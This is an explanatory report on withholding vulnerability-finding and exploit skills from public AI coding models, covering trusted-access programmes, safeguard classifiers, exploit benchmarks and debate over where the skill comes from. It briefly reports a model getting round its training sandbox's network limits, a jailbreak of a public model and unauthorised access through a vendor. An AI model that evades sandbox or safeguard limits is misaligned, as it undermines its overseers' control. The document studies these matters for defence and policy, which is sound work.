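# Withholding vulnerability-finding skill when a general coding model is released

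## What is being held back, and from whom?

AI models that write and debug code well can also find security flaws in it, and some can turn those flaws into working attacks. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, began selling their newest models to the public with part of this skill blocked, while giving vetted security teams fuller access. The skill is dual use because a bank's own staff and a thief look for the same holes in the bank's software, and a model that helps one can help the other. Both companies are trying to withhold this skill from some customers while selling everyone a general model that relies on much the same abilities for coding and other work.

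### The security terms, from one bug

FFmpeg is a free library for encoding and decoding video, and nearly every major service that handles video relies on it. Its source code, the human-readable text that programmers write, is public, so attackers and defenders can read the same code. A compiler translates source code into a compiled binary, the machine instructions that a processor runs. With closed commercial software, outsiders usually have only the binary and must work out the program's logic from it, which researchers call reverse engineering.

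A vulnerability is a flaw in software that somebody could abuse. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes one that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found in FFmpeg's decoder for H.264, a common video format. H.264 divides each frame into slices, and the decoder keeps a table of which slice owns each block of the picture. The table's entries are 16-bit numbers, and the code uses the largest one, 65,535, to mean "no slice owns this position yet". The counter that numbers the slices can go higher than that. Real video has a handful of slices per frame, so this normally does no harm. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which has the same number as the "no owner" marker. When the decoder checks whether the position next to a block belongs to the same slice, it gets a match for a neighbour that doesn't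 exist, writes outside the memory meant for the picture, and crashes.

The mistake in FFmpeg's code dates from 2003, and a 2010 rewrite made it exploitable. Until 2026 it was a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's developers do not know about. Once they released a fix, it became an N-day, a known flaw that still endangers anyone who has not installed the patch.

Many people had already searched FFmpeg for bugs, often by fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of randomly generated files and watches for crashes. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. Presumably a random file almost never contains a frame with 65,536 slices, but a reader of the code who notices that the two number sizes don't match can build one on purpose.

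An exploit is a working attack that uses a vulnerability, typically to run the attacker's own code on the victim's machine. An exploit for the FFmpeg bug would need a video file that makes a few stray bytes land in exactly the right place in memory, which Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to achieve. So vulnerability discovery (finding the flaw) and exploit development (turning a known flaw into an attack) are separate skills, and a model can be much better at one than the other. Mythos Preview also found a flaw in a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps different cloud customers apart on one computer, but failed to produce a functional exploit for it.

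Sometimes there is hardly any gap between finding a bug and having an attack. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, the same model found a bug that lets anyone remotely crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over the network. Some firewalls run on OpenBSD, and crashing a firewall is itself an attack.

Modern software often has several layers of defence, and an exploit chain combines several vulnerabilities to get through them. A web browser, for instance, runs each page's code inside a sandbox that limits its access to the rest of the computer. An attacker who exploits a memory error in the code that handles pages controls only the sandbox and needs another flaw to get out. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote a browser exploit that combined four vulnerabilities to escape both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. A bug that looks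 minor alone may therefore be very useful to someone who has the other vulnerabilities in the chain.

### Four parts of a released product

What a customer buys as "a model" has four parts, and a developer can hold a capability back at any of them.

A model's weights are the numbers, learned from data, that turn an input into an answer. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of the models discussed here on servers that they or their cloud partners control, and sell access to the models. A developer who publishes weights cannot recall them, and people who download them can run the model without the developer's filters.

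Training sets a model's weights and so determines what the model can do. Developers also train models to refuse some requests. Later training can add a skill, loosen the refusals or try to remove a skill. Researchers call trying to remove a skill unlearning.

The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts and a way to divide up work. The scaffold used for the FFmpeg and OpenBSD findings was fairly simple. Carlini and colleagues put the target program in a container cut off from the internet, ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, there with Mythos Preview, and gave it a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. They first had the model rank every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to hold interesting bugs, then set separate copies to work on different files, and finally had a fresh copy judge whether each reported bug was real and worth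 attention. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost under $20,000. Customers can write similar scaffolds themselves, so a developer fully controls only the tools it ships.

The safeguards work while the model is in use. The main kind is a safeguard classifier, a separate AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks or reroutes those it rates as risky. When a question to Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, triggers the safeguards, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026). *Same model, different safeguards* (Nachez) describes this layer as a configuration applied when the model runs, separate from the weights, which is how Anthropic can sell one underlying model as two products. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists penetration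 testing (an authorised mock attack on a system) and exploit generation among the tasks blocked in the later version, Fable 5.2.

A general model's trained refusals can withhold help with advanced security work even when the system-level safeguards around the model are off. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models complied with requests for such work, including building exploit chains and bypassing authentication. GPT‑5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's general model, completed 1.5% of the requests with every safeguard on and 2.0% with the system-level safeguards off. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which OpenAI made by training Sol further on security tasks and training it to refuse less, completed 95.0%. Switching off the system-level safeguards made little difference because Sol's trained refusals remained, though those safeguards might have stopped many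 of the same requests if Sol had been willing to answer them. These are OpenAI's own figures on its own test, and they measure willingness more than skill. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber is a cyber-specialised model, which OpenAI calls "cybersecurity-specific". Such a model is a version of a general model with further training or looser refusals for security work, and only vetted users get it.

A developer can also use the scaffold, the software around a model, to offer the model's bug-finding skill for a fixed task. Help Net Security reports that business customers outside Anthropic's vetting programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities and tracks the fixes.

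The developer can instead hold back the whole product. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, GPT‑6 Astra, had "critical" cyber capabilities, a level above the "high" rating of its earlier models. It delayed the release (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026). When Astra came out in September, OpenAI did not make all of its security capabilities equally accessible (Campus Technology, *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026).

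### Staged release and trusted access

Staged release means giving a model or capability to a chosen group first and to others later. In security, the usual argument for it is that defenders can find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool. Trusted access is a programme for choosing that group, in which the developer checks users' identity and purpose and loosens safeguards for those it approves.

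On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, said it did not plan to make the model generally available, and launched Project Glasswing. It gave eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations access to the model to search their own and open-source code for flaws, with up to $100 million in usage credits. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members, including power, water and healthcare organisations, each of which first had to meet the company's security requirements. It also said that safeguards good enough for a general release did not yet exist. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week later. In October, it said that Glasswing's members would move into the top tier of a larger scheme, the Cyber Verification Program.

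OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which launched on 12 May and grew out of an earlier programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, according to Turner (2026), *OpenAI Brings Frontier AI Models to Cyber Defence With Daybreak*. Since August it has had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general models such as GPT‑5.6 Sol without the system-level filters, and Daybreak Red gives them the cyber-specialised models for work such as validating exploits. OpenAI checks identities, monitors use and requires legal attestations. In September it committed $1 billion to subsidised access and support (Mboizi, 2026, *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands*). On 5 November it introduced a newer specialised model, GPT‑6 Cyber (OpenAI, *GPT‑6 Cyber*). The model is a version of Astra and went first to selected Red customers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found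 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed*.

In practice, the skill is withheld from everyone who has not passed a check, whatever their intentions. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has the most detailed rules. Anyone can use the public models to review code, patch known issues and sort through security alerts. The lowest tier adds malware analysis and checking whether a vulnerability is real. Individuals, such as independent researchers, can apply for it with a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Exploit development and mock attacks are open only to organisations, which need evidence such as professional certifications and may approve up to 75 users. The highest tier, for testing systems such as power grids, allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant with the US government. The restrictions therefore limit the public's offensive work most,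 and its ordinary search for bugs much less.

The restrictions shut out many legitimate defenders. Organisations lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview for two months before June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), and an Anthropic product manager conceded that some legitimate security work would be routed away from Fable 5. OpenAI has said, in a post quoted by CyberScoop, that it does not want to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", though any vetting programme does some of that. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* raises the case of schools, hospitals and utilities, which are outside the programmes and short of money for good defences. The restrictions can also fail to keep people out. At least one group got unauthorised access to Mythos Preview through one of Anthropic's vendors, according to the same article.

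The releases that matter most for the argument all fall within seven months. Anthropic announced the most recent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Release | Developer | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Glasswing members only |
| Between 7 April and 2 June | Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | The public, with safeguards |
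| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | The public, with safeguards |
| 9 June | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Glasswing members at first |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | The public, with safeguards |
| 10 August | GPT‑5.6‑Cyber | OpenAI | Daybreak Red customers |
| September | GPT‑6 Astra | OpenAI | The public, without its full security capabilities |
| 5 November | GPT‑6 Cyber | OpenAI | Selected Daybreak Red customers |
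| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Fable: the public, with safeguards. Mythos: vetted organisations |

The date range for Opus 4.7 comes from Anthropic's posts. On 7 April the company still called Opus 4.6 its next-best model after Mythos Preview, and by 2 June Opus 4.8 was public. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were also interrupted soon after launch, when a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) prompted US export controls. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported their return on 1 July.

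### The question for a developer

Can a developer release a strong general coding model to everyone and still hold back its strongest security skill? It would be easy if the skill were a separate feature that somebody had added on purpose. Anthropic says that it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for security work and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, there may be no separate piece to leave out. The developer then has these options, and can combine them:

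- leave security material out of the training, in the hope that the skill does not develop;
- train the skill out of the finished model by unlearning;
- let the model keep the skill and have classifiers block or reroute risky requests;
- limit what the model can do on its own, for instance by denying it network access or the ability to run code;
- give the public a general model with tight refusals and keep a cyber-specialised version for vetted users;
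- delay the whole model, coding skill included, until defenders have had time to prepare or better safeguards exist.

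## Why does learning to code bring skill at finding vulnerabilities?

Looking for a security flaw mostly means reading code closely and testing guesses about how it could go wrong. Programmers do the same when they fix ordinary bugs, so a good coding model already has most of the method. Exploit development has less in common with everyday programming. The main dispute about where Claude Mythos Preview's skill came from is much more about exploits than bug-finding.

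### The steps of a bug hunt

Each step Mythos Preview takes to find a vulnerability resembles a part of ordinary software work. In a typical run, Carlini and colleagues write, the model reads the code, guesses what flaws it might contain, runs the program to check each guess, and adds debugging output when it needs more information. It repeats this process until it either reports that it found nothing or describes the bug and how to reproduce it.

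| Step | In debugging or code review | In vulnerability discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Read unfamiliar code | Work out what a function does before changing it | The same, starting with code that handles data from strangers |
| Infer what the programmer took for granted | Ask what must be true for the code to work | Ask which of those conditions an outsider could break |
| Find an input that breaks the assumption | Build a case that reproduces a reported fault | Build a case that no ordinary user would send |
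| Run a test | Check for a wrong answer or a crash | Check for a crash or an illegal use of memory |
| Revise | Drop the wrong explanation and try another | The same |

Debugging usually starts from a symptom, such as a customer's complaint. Vulnerability hunters have no symptom to go on, and neither do code reviewers, who read a colleague's change before it goes into use and try to imagine what could go wrong. Code review is probably the closest that ordinary software work comes to vulnerability hunting.

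### A parser with a missing check

A parser is the part of a program that takes in data and splits it into its pieces. Suppose one receives messages that contain a person's name. Each message starts with a number that gives the length of the name, and the programmer has set aside enough memory for 64 characters:

```
n = read_number(message)    // the sender chooses this number
copy(name, message, n)      // "name" has room for 64 characters
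```

The program works for years because nobody who fills in the sign-up form has a name longer than 64 characters. But the sender chooses `n`, and the code never compares it with 64. If somebody sends a 65-character name, a program in a language such as C will write the last character into memory that belongs to something else.

A reviewer fixes this with one line that rejects any message in which `n` is above 64. To write that line, she has to notice that an outsider controls `n` and that the space has a fixed size, and an attacker has to notice the same two things. A careful reviewer will also add a test that sends a 65-character name, so that nobody brings the bug back by accident, and an attacker would start from that same input.

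The rest of the loop is also the same for both of them. If another part of the program already rejects any message whose length field is above 64, the bug is harmless for now and both have to look for another route to the same code. Both might also spot a second missing check. If the sender puts 60 in the length field but supplies only five characters, the program also copies the next 55 characters in memory. Heartbleed, the 2014 bug in the encryption library OpenSSL, was a mistake of this kind, and it let outsiders read private data from servers.

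The reviewer arguably has the harder job. Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) rates patching as harder than finding, because a patch has to remove the flaw and leave everything else working. When the company had Claude Sonnet 4.5 patch known vulnerabilities, a Claude model grading the patches judged only 15% of them equivalent to the human fix, though some of the others may have been correct in a different way. To repair a missing check that no one has pointed out, a model first has to notice that it is missing. So a developer that wants its public model to catch and fix bugs like this one has to leave it able to find them.

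Finding vulnerabilities does take something beyond coding skill. Wysopal, in an article on security testing, warns that software testers tend to check that each feature works, when they should start from the places where an outsider can feed in data without logging in. Votipka (2020), in *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, compared how experts and non-experts search for vulnerabilities. Both groups followed the same process, but they differed in the variety of security experience that informed their searches. The study was of people, but it suggests that a coding model might lack a large stock of past flaws to compare new code with. A model can learn much of that from the huge number of bug reports and fixes that programmers publish. Carlini and colleagues credit language models with "encyclopedic knowledge of prior bugs".

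Models could already find security flaws well before Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6, a model on general sale, ordinary debugging and fuzzing tools but no special instructions or security knowledge, and it found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source code. Anthropic describes more than 500 of the validated findings as high-severity, which would exclude harmless crashes.

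### What exploit development adds

In the parser example, the extra characters overwrite whatever the program stores next to the name. If that is another name, the result is garbled text. To run their own code, attackers need the neighboring data to be something they can exploit, such as the address of the next instruction, and they have to replace it with a useful value without crashing the program first. They also need to know where things are in memory, and modern operating systems randomize addresses to prevent this. Ordinary programming gives little practice at any of this, because a developer who learns that a program writes past the end of its memory just fixes the bug.

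Exploit writers build and combine primitives, which are small, reliable abilities such as reading a chosen piece of memory. In one of the Linux exploits that Carlini and colleagues describe, Mythos Preview started with a flaw that gave it only a limited ability to read memory. The model used that flaw to find where the data it needed was stored, then used a separate bug in the code that schedules network traffic to gain full administrator rights. Both flaws were already public, and the work took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

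Two new benchmarks measure exploitation separately from discovery by giving the model the flaw at the start. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's results on both. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. It divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the attacker chooses, and a program checks each one.

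Every model could trigger the flaws. Only Opus 4.6 and later models made any progress in building primitives from them, and only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of V8's internal sandbox. It ran arbitrary code using 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model did this with the standard setup, though one did it twice with its own proprietary scaffold.

ExploitGym, the other benchmark, covers 898 flaws and allows two hours for each. Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 cases and Opus 4.6 in 15. The testers switched off several common defences, so those counts overstate what either model could do to a well-protected system. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, though the academics behind ExploitBench checked the results and transcripts.

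The models performed similarly at triggering a known bug but differed widely at turning it into an attack. If ordinary coding ability led to both skills equally, this pattern would need some explanation.

### How large was the jump?

Anthropic's main evidence comes from two of its own tests. In one, it ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program accepts input) in about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst crash on five tiers, from a basic crash at tier 1 to a full control-flow hijack at tier 5, in which the attacker decides which instructions the program runs next.

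| Model | Tiers 1 and 2 | Tier 3 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | 150 to 175 at tier 1 and about 100 at tier 2 for each model | One tier-3 crash each |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | A handful at tiers 3 and 4, and ten at tier 5 |

Mythos Preview produced more than twice as many low-tier crashes as its predecessors. The bigger change was at the highest tier, where its predecessors had no hijacks and it achieved ten, all on fully patched software.

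The other test used vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it 181 times, and in 29 more cases it gained control of the processor's registers, a step short of a full exploit. Carlini and colleagues ran the exploits in a test program that lacked Firefox's sandbox and other defences, so none of the 181 would have taken over a real user's computer without further work.

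The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model, and reports in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it solved 73% of expert-level challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden string. No model could complete any challenge at that level before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

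AI models were already improving quickly, so some jump was to be expected. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimated how much of the jump was unusual. It combined about fifteen security benchmarks into a single index and fitted a line to the scores since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT‑5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5). Most of the benchmarks measure exploitation, so the index is much stronger evidence about exploitation than about discovery.

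Epoch AI found the evidence on discovery much harder to interpret. The best models were already close to the top score on every benchmark it had for finding flaws in source code, so it looked instead at the number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations. That number was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. The rise could mean Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. It could also mean people spent far more on looking for them, since Glasswing's members had free credits to do so.

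The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one more low-severity flaw and made four false reports, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI infers that earlier models had already found nearly everything Mythos Preview would have. That seems a bit strong to infer from one project, because a heavily audited program may have few flaws left. AISLE, a security startup, claims that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, but recognising a flaw is easier than finding it unprompted in a large codebase.

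The closest to a direct comparison is a later version of Anthropic's crash test, which Epoch AI cites. Opus 4.8 triggered a crash 61.5% of the time, Mythos Preview 76.7% and Mythos 5 80%. The Mythos models have a real lead, but it is far smaller than the difference between 2 Firefox exploits and 181. Epoch AI thinks the practical gains in discovery are mostly fewer false reports and better judgement of which flaws matter. A model that can build an exploit can use it to check that a bug is real, so skill at finding bugs and skill at exploiting them help each other.

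### Where the skill came from

Anthropic says it "did not explicitly train" this skill and that general progress produced it. Carlini and colleagues add that the improvements that made the model better at patching vulnerabilities also made it better at exploiting them. The test results show that the skill is substantial but not which part of the training produced it, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of its origin.

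The company had also deliberately trained an earlier model in security. In October 2025 it described the hacking skills of earlier Claude models as byproducts of building a useful assistant, but said a small team had worked on making Sonnet 4.5 better at finding and patching flaws, while avoiding work that clearly favours attackers, such as advanced exploitation and malware. Sonnet 4.5 then matched or beat Opus 4.1, a more expensive model two months older, at finding vulnerabilities. It isn't public whether anything from that project carried over into Mythos Preview's training.

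Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* reports that GPT‑5.3‑Codex, released on 5 February 2026, was the first model OpenAI had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. OpenAI does not claim that the model's skill at this came only from learning to code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026) describes the same model as its most capable coding agent to date, so the security training went into a general product.

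In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (Beren, 2026), Beren Millidge, who works on training smaller models, offers the main rival explanation. He suspects that Anthropic trained Mythos Preview directly on cyberattacks through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program checks whether each attempt succeeded, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. AI researchers call each task, together with its checker, an environment.

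His argument has several parts:

- When one particular skill shoots up, the cause is usually targeted practice of this kind, as he thinks it was for competition maths and programming. Larger models trained on more text tend to improve more evenly.
- Mythos Preview's scores fit that pattern, with huge gains in security, substantial ones in coding and smaller ones in most other areas.
- Cyberattacks suit the method almost perfectly. There is endless software to practise on, and it is far easier to check that an attack worked than to devise one.
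- Anthropic already had practice environments for coding, and it had tests of hacking skill from its safety work that it could easily have converted.

Coding ability still matters a lot here, because a model that never succeeds at a task gets no reward to learn from. He thinks skill at ordinary software work let the model succeed often enough to start improving.

Millidge calls his explanation highly speculative and says he has no inside information. He also writes that, as far as he can tell, Anthropic never states where the skill came from, but Carlini and colleagues do state it. His explanation can therefore be right only if their statement is wrong or uses "explicitly" in a narrow sense. His best evidence is the pattern of scores, but I don't think it settles much, because a general improvement could produce a similar pattern.

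Suppose that finding a certain flaw requires getting 3 steps right and exploiting it requires getting 20 right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time finds the flaw in 0.8³, or 51%, of its attempts and exploits it in 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If general training raises the success rate per step to 95%, those figures become 86% and 36%. Without any security training, the success rate for finding the flaw less than doubles, while the rate for exploiting it rises about thirtyfold. Real exploits don't consist of independent, equally hard steps, and models can go back and correct mistakes, so the exact numbers mean little. But steady progress in general skill could still produce a sudden jump in successful exploits.

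Zvi makes a similar argument in *Claude Mythos #3*. He thinks that Mythos Preview fits the trend, given its larger size and the time that had passed, and that it crossed a threshold beyond which these skills became frightening.

Differences between versions of the model give some support to Millidge's view. In AISI's tests, an early version finished the company-network attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer one finished it in six. The newer version also completed a second simulation, on which the early version had got stuck. Epoch AI puts the early version close to GPT‑5.5 and the version that Anthropic gave its partners well ahead. Versions of one model normally differ in how much further training they have had, not in size, so a good part of the lead probably came late in training, as Millidge would expect. But practice on ordinary coding tasks also comes late, so it could explain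 the lead too.

Some of the skill may also come from unintended practice during training, which fits neither account neatly. Anthropic has acknowledged that in about 0.01% of attempts, Mythos Preview got round the network restrictions of its training environments to download data that made a task easier. If the training rewarded those attempts, the model got some practice at breaking out of sandboxes. How much it learned from this is unknown.

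A measured correlation between general and cyber ability would help answer this, but the closest published substitute is probably a comparison of growth rates. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* rates security tasks by how long they take a human expert and estimates the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time. In February 2026, AISI calculated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from similar measurements of software engineering by METR, a research non-profit.

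We would expect this similarity if the two skills grow together, but it is weak evidence that one causes the other, because developers could have been training hard on both. The match also depends partly on the date of the estimates, since AISI's estimate for cyber tasks was still 8 months in November 2025.

Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 were then far above AISI's cyber trend, whereas adding Mythos Preview to METR's data shortens the software doubling time only to 4 months. Hacking skill may therefore have grown faster than coding skill, which would be consistent with Millidge's account, but AISI doesn't know whether the two models mark a new trend. Mythos Preview also completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so the test couldn't measure the limit of its abilities.

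### What each account predicts

If Anthropic is right, a developer gains little by keeping security exercises out of training. Each better coding model would also be better at exploits, and trying to remove the skill afterwards would probably damage the coding ability it depends on. The developer would have to rely on controls around the model, such as classifiers and vetting, or delay the release.

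If Millidge is right, developers can partly choose how good a model is at exploits. A developer could leave the attack environments out of training and sell a general model that writes excellent code but is much weaker at building attacks. It could then add those environments to make a cyber-specialised version for vetted users.

By the same reasoning, the skill is easy for others to copy. Beren Millidge thinks that practice environments are the scarce ingredient, that a huge underlying model isn't necessary, and that existing open models could reach a similar level within a year with the right training. Anyone can retrain a model with published weights, but customers can't do this to Anthropic's and OpenAI's leading models, whose weights are private. In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic similarly expected models at Mythos's level to be widely available in 6 to 12 months.

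The two accounts hardly differ on vulnerability discovery. Neither gives a developer reason to expect that a strong coding model could be poor at finding flaws, since Millidge himself treats coding skill as the starting point. They disagree about exploits, and the cleanest way to decide between them would be to train the same model twice, once with security tasks and once without, and compare the results. Anthropic later did something close to half of this experiment when it chose not to train Claude Opus 5 on cyber tasks. It reports that the model came close to Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities but remained well behind at exploiting them.

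## Does leaving security out of training keep the skill out?

The closest thing to a public experiment on this option is Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says it chose not to train on cyber tasks. Opus 5 lagged behind the restricted Claude Mythos 5 only at exploit development, and even there it was far better than the previous Opus, which also had no cyber training. Two months later, an Opus model had caught up with Mythos 5.

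### What Anthropic left out

Anthropic writes in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, the safety and testing report it publishes with each new model, that it "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks. It attributes whatever skill the model has to general improvement. According to Quartz (2026), the company had made the same choice for Opus 4.8, whose system card is dated 28 May (Anthropic, 2026), eight weeks before Opus 5 came out. Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5, from its cheaper Sonnet line, in similar terms. With Opus 4.7, it had gone further and tried to reduce the skill.

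A developer can leave security out of training to different degrees. A model first learns from a large body of text, and the developer could filter out exploit write-ups, lists of known flaws and hacking tutorials. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the developer could also drop every task that rewards finding or exploiting a flaw. Anthropic's statement is about the tasks. For the text, Anthropic says it removed duplicates and filtered with classifiers but doesn't mention removing security material, so Opus 5 was probably trained on many published bug reports and exploits.

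Even the practice tasks are hard to divide into security and non-security work. A model that practises fixing bugs like the parser's missing check is also learning to recognise vulnerabilities, and the word "deliberately" allows any number of such exercises. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports a narrower claim, that Anthropic avoided training Opus 5 directly on *offensive* cyber tasks. If that wording is accurate, Anthropic may have kept practice at patching in the training, though nobody outside the company can check.

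### How the tests work

Anthropic ran all four tests below with its filters off, so the scores measure what the model can do, not what the public would get from it.

**OSS-Fuzz** is a later version of the crash test described earlier, named after the Google project that supplies its entry points. It uses about 830 entry points from 228 projects and gives the model no hint about where a flaw might be. The five tiers are now scores from 0.2 to 1.0. At 0.6 the model can steer a pointer to an address it chooses, and at 0.8 it can write a chosen value to a chosen place. Any score above zero means the model found a flaw, but only 1.0, the control-flow hijack, counts as a full exploit.

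**Firefox 147** is the browser exploit test described earlier, again run without the sandbox. The model gets 50 categories of crash and has to turn one into an attack that copies a secret file. It has five attempts for each category, 250 in all. Gaining control of the processor's registers earns half marks.

**ExploitBench** uses the 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine and the 16 capabilities described earlier. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it. Anthropic ran the model on each flaw five times in each of two modes, for 410 runs in total. In one mode the model makes a single uninterrupted attempt, and in the other the software prompts it to keep trying if it gives up early.

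CyScenarioBench, built by the security company Irregular, measures whether a model can plan and carry out a whole operation. Its scenarios draw on real incidents and take place in simulated networks, with monitoring that responds to the attacker and simulated employees who vary in how careful they are. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that no model can have read about them. Anthropic used nine of them and averaged the success rates.

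| Test | What the figure counts | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Share of the gap that Opus 5 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz | Targets with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts ending in a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| ExploitBench | Runs ending in the attacker's code running, out of 410 | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
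| CyScenarioBench | Attempts that succeeded | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

The last column is simple arithmetic: the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, divided by the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5.

The table's success rate for Opus 4.8 may be wrong. Epoch AI reported 61.5% for Opus 4.8 on this crash test, while Anthropic's card for Opus 5 lists 38.5% for the same model. The two figures add up to exactly 100%, so one of them is probably the model's failure rate. If 61.5% is the correct success rate, Opus 5 still closed about 97% of the gap to Mythos 5, but it improved on Opus 4.8 by 18 percentage points instead of 41.

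### Discovery

On Anthropic's test, Opus 5 finds flaws about as often as the model Anthropic reserves for vetted users. If Anthropic left cyber tasks out of training to limit this skill, it didn't work. Anthropic doesn't seem to have expected it to, since it lets every Opus 5 customer search source code for vulnerabilities.

The near-tie may make Opus 5 look slightly better than it is, because the test could be close to its ceiling. Mythos 5.1, the next restricted model, scored 78.7%, so three models with very different exploit results were within 1.3 points of one another. The test also gives credit for any memory crash, and doesn't measure whether a model can tell a serious flaw from a trivial one or avoid false reports. Epoch AI thought most of the Mythos models' advantage in discovery was in those two skills.

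Anthropic also cites the Firefox test as evidence that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding vulnerabilities, because the two models earned at least half marks almost equally often. But the models are given the crashes at the start of that test, so half marks measure progress at exploiting vulnerabilities, not finding them.

On Firefox, Opus 5 starts an exploit about as reliably as Mythos 5, and nearly all of the difference between them comes from finishing it. Opus 5 gained control of the registers or better in 218 of its 250 attempts, and Mythos 5 did so in 225. From there, Mythos 5 went on to a full exploit 98% of the time, compared with 60% for Opus 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8.

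### Exploitation lagged and still rose steeply

Anthropic presents Opus 5's lag behind Mythos 5 as deliberate, according to SecurityWeek, and the test results are consistent with that. On OSS-Fuzz, the only test in which the model has to find a flaw itself and then exploit it, Opus 5 wrote 4 full exploits and Mythos 5 wrote 13. Counts that small are partly luck, but Opus 5 also wrote fewer full exploits on every other test.

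The comparison with Opus 4.8 is much less reassuring. Neither Opus model was trained on cyber tasks, yet successful runs on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. The increase probably isn't due to model size, since Anthropic charges the same price per token (a word fragment that models read or write) for both. Sonnet 5, which also had no targeted training, had no successful runs. Results under the same training policy therefore varied widely with the models' general capability. A developer who relies on leaving cyber tasks out of training can't assume that the next model will be no better at them than the last.

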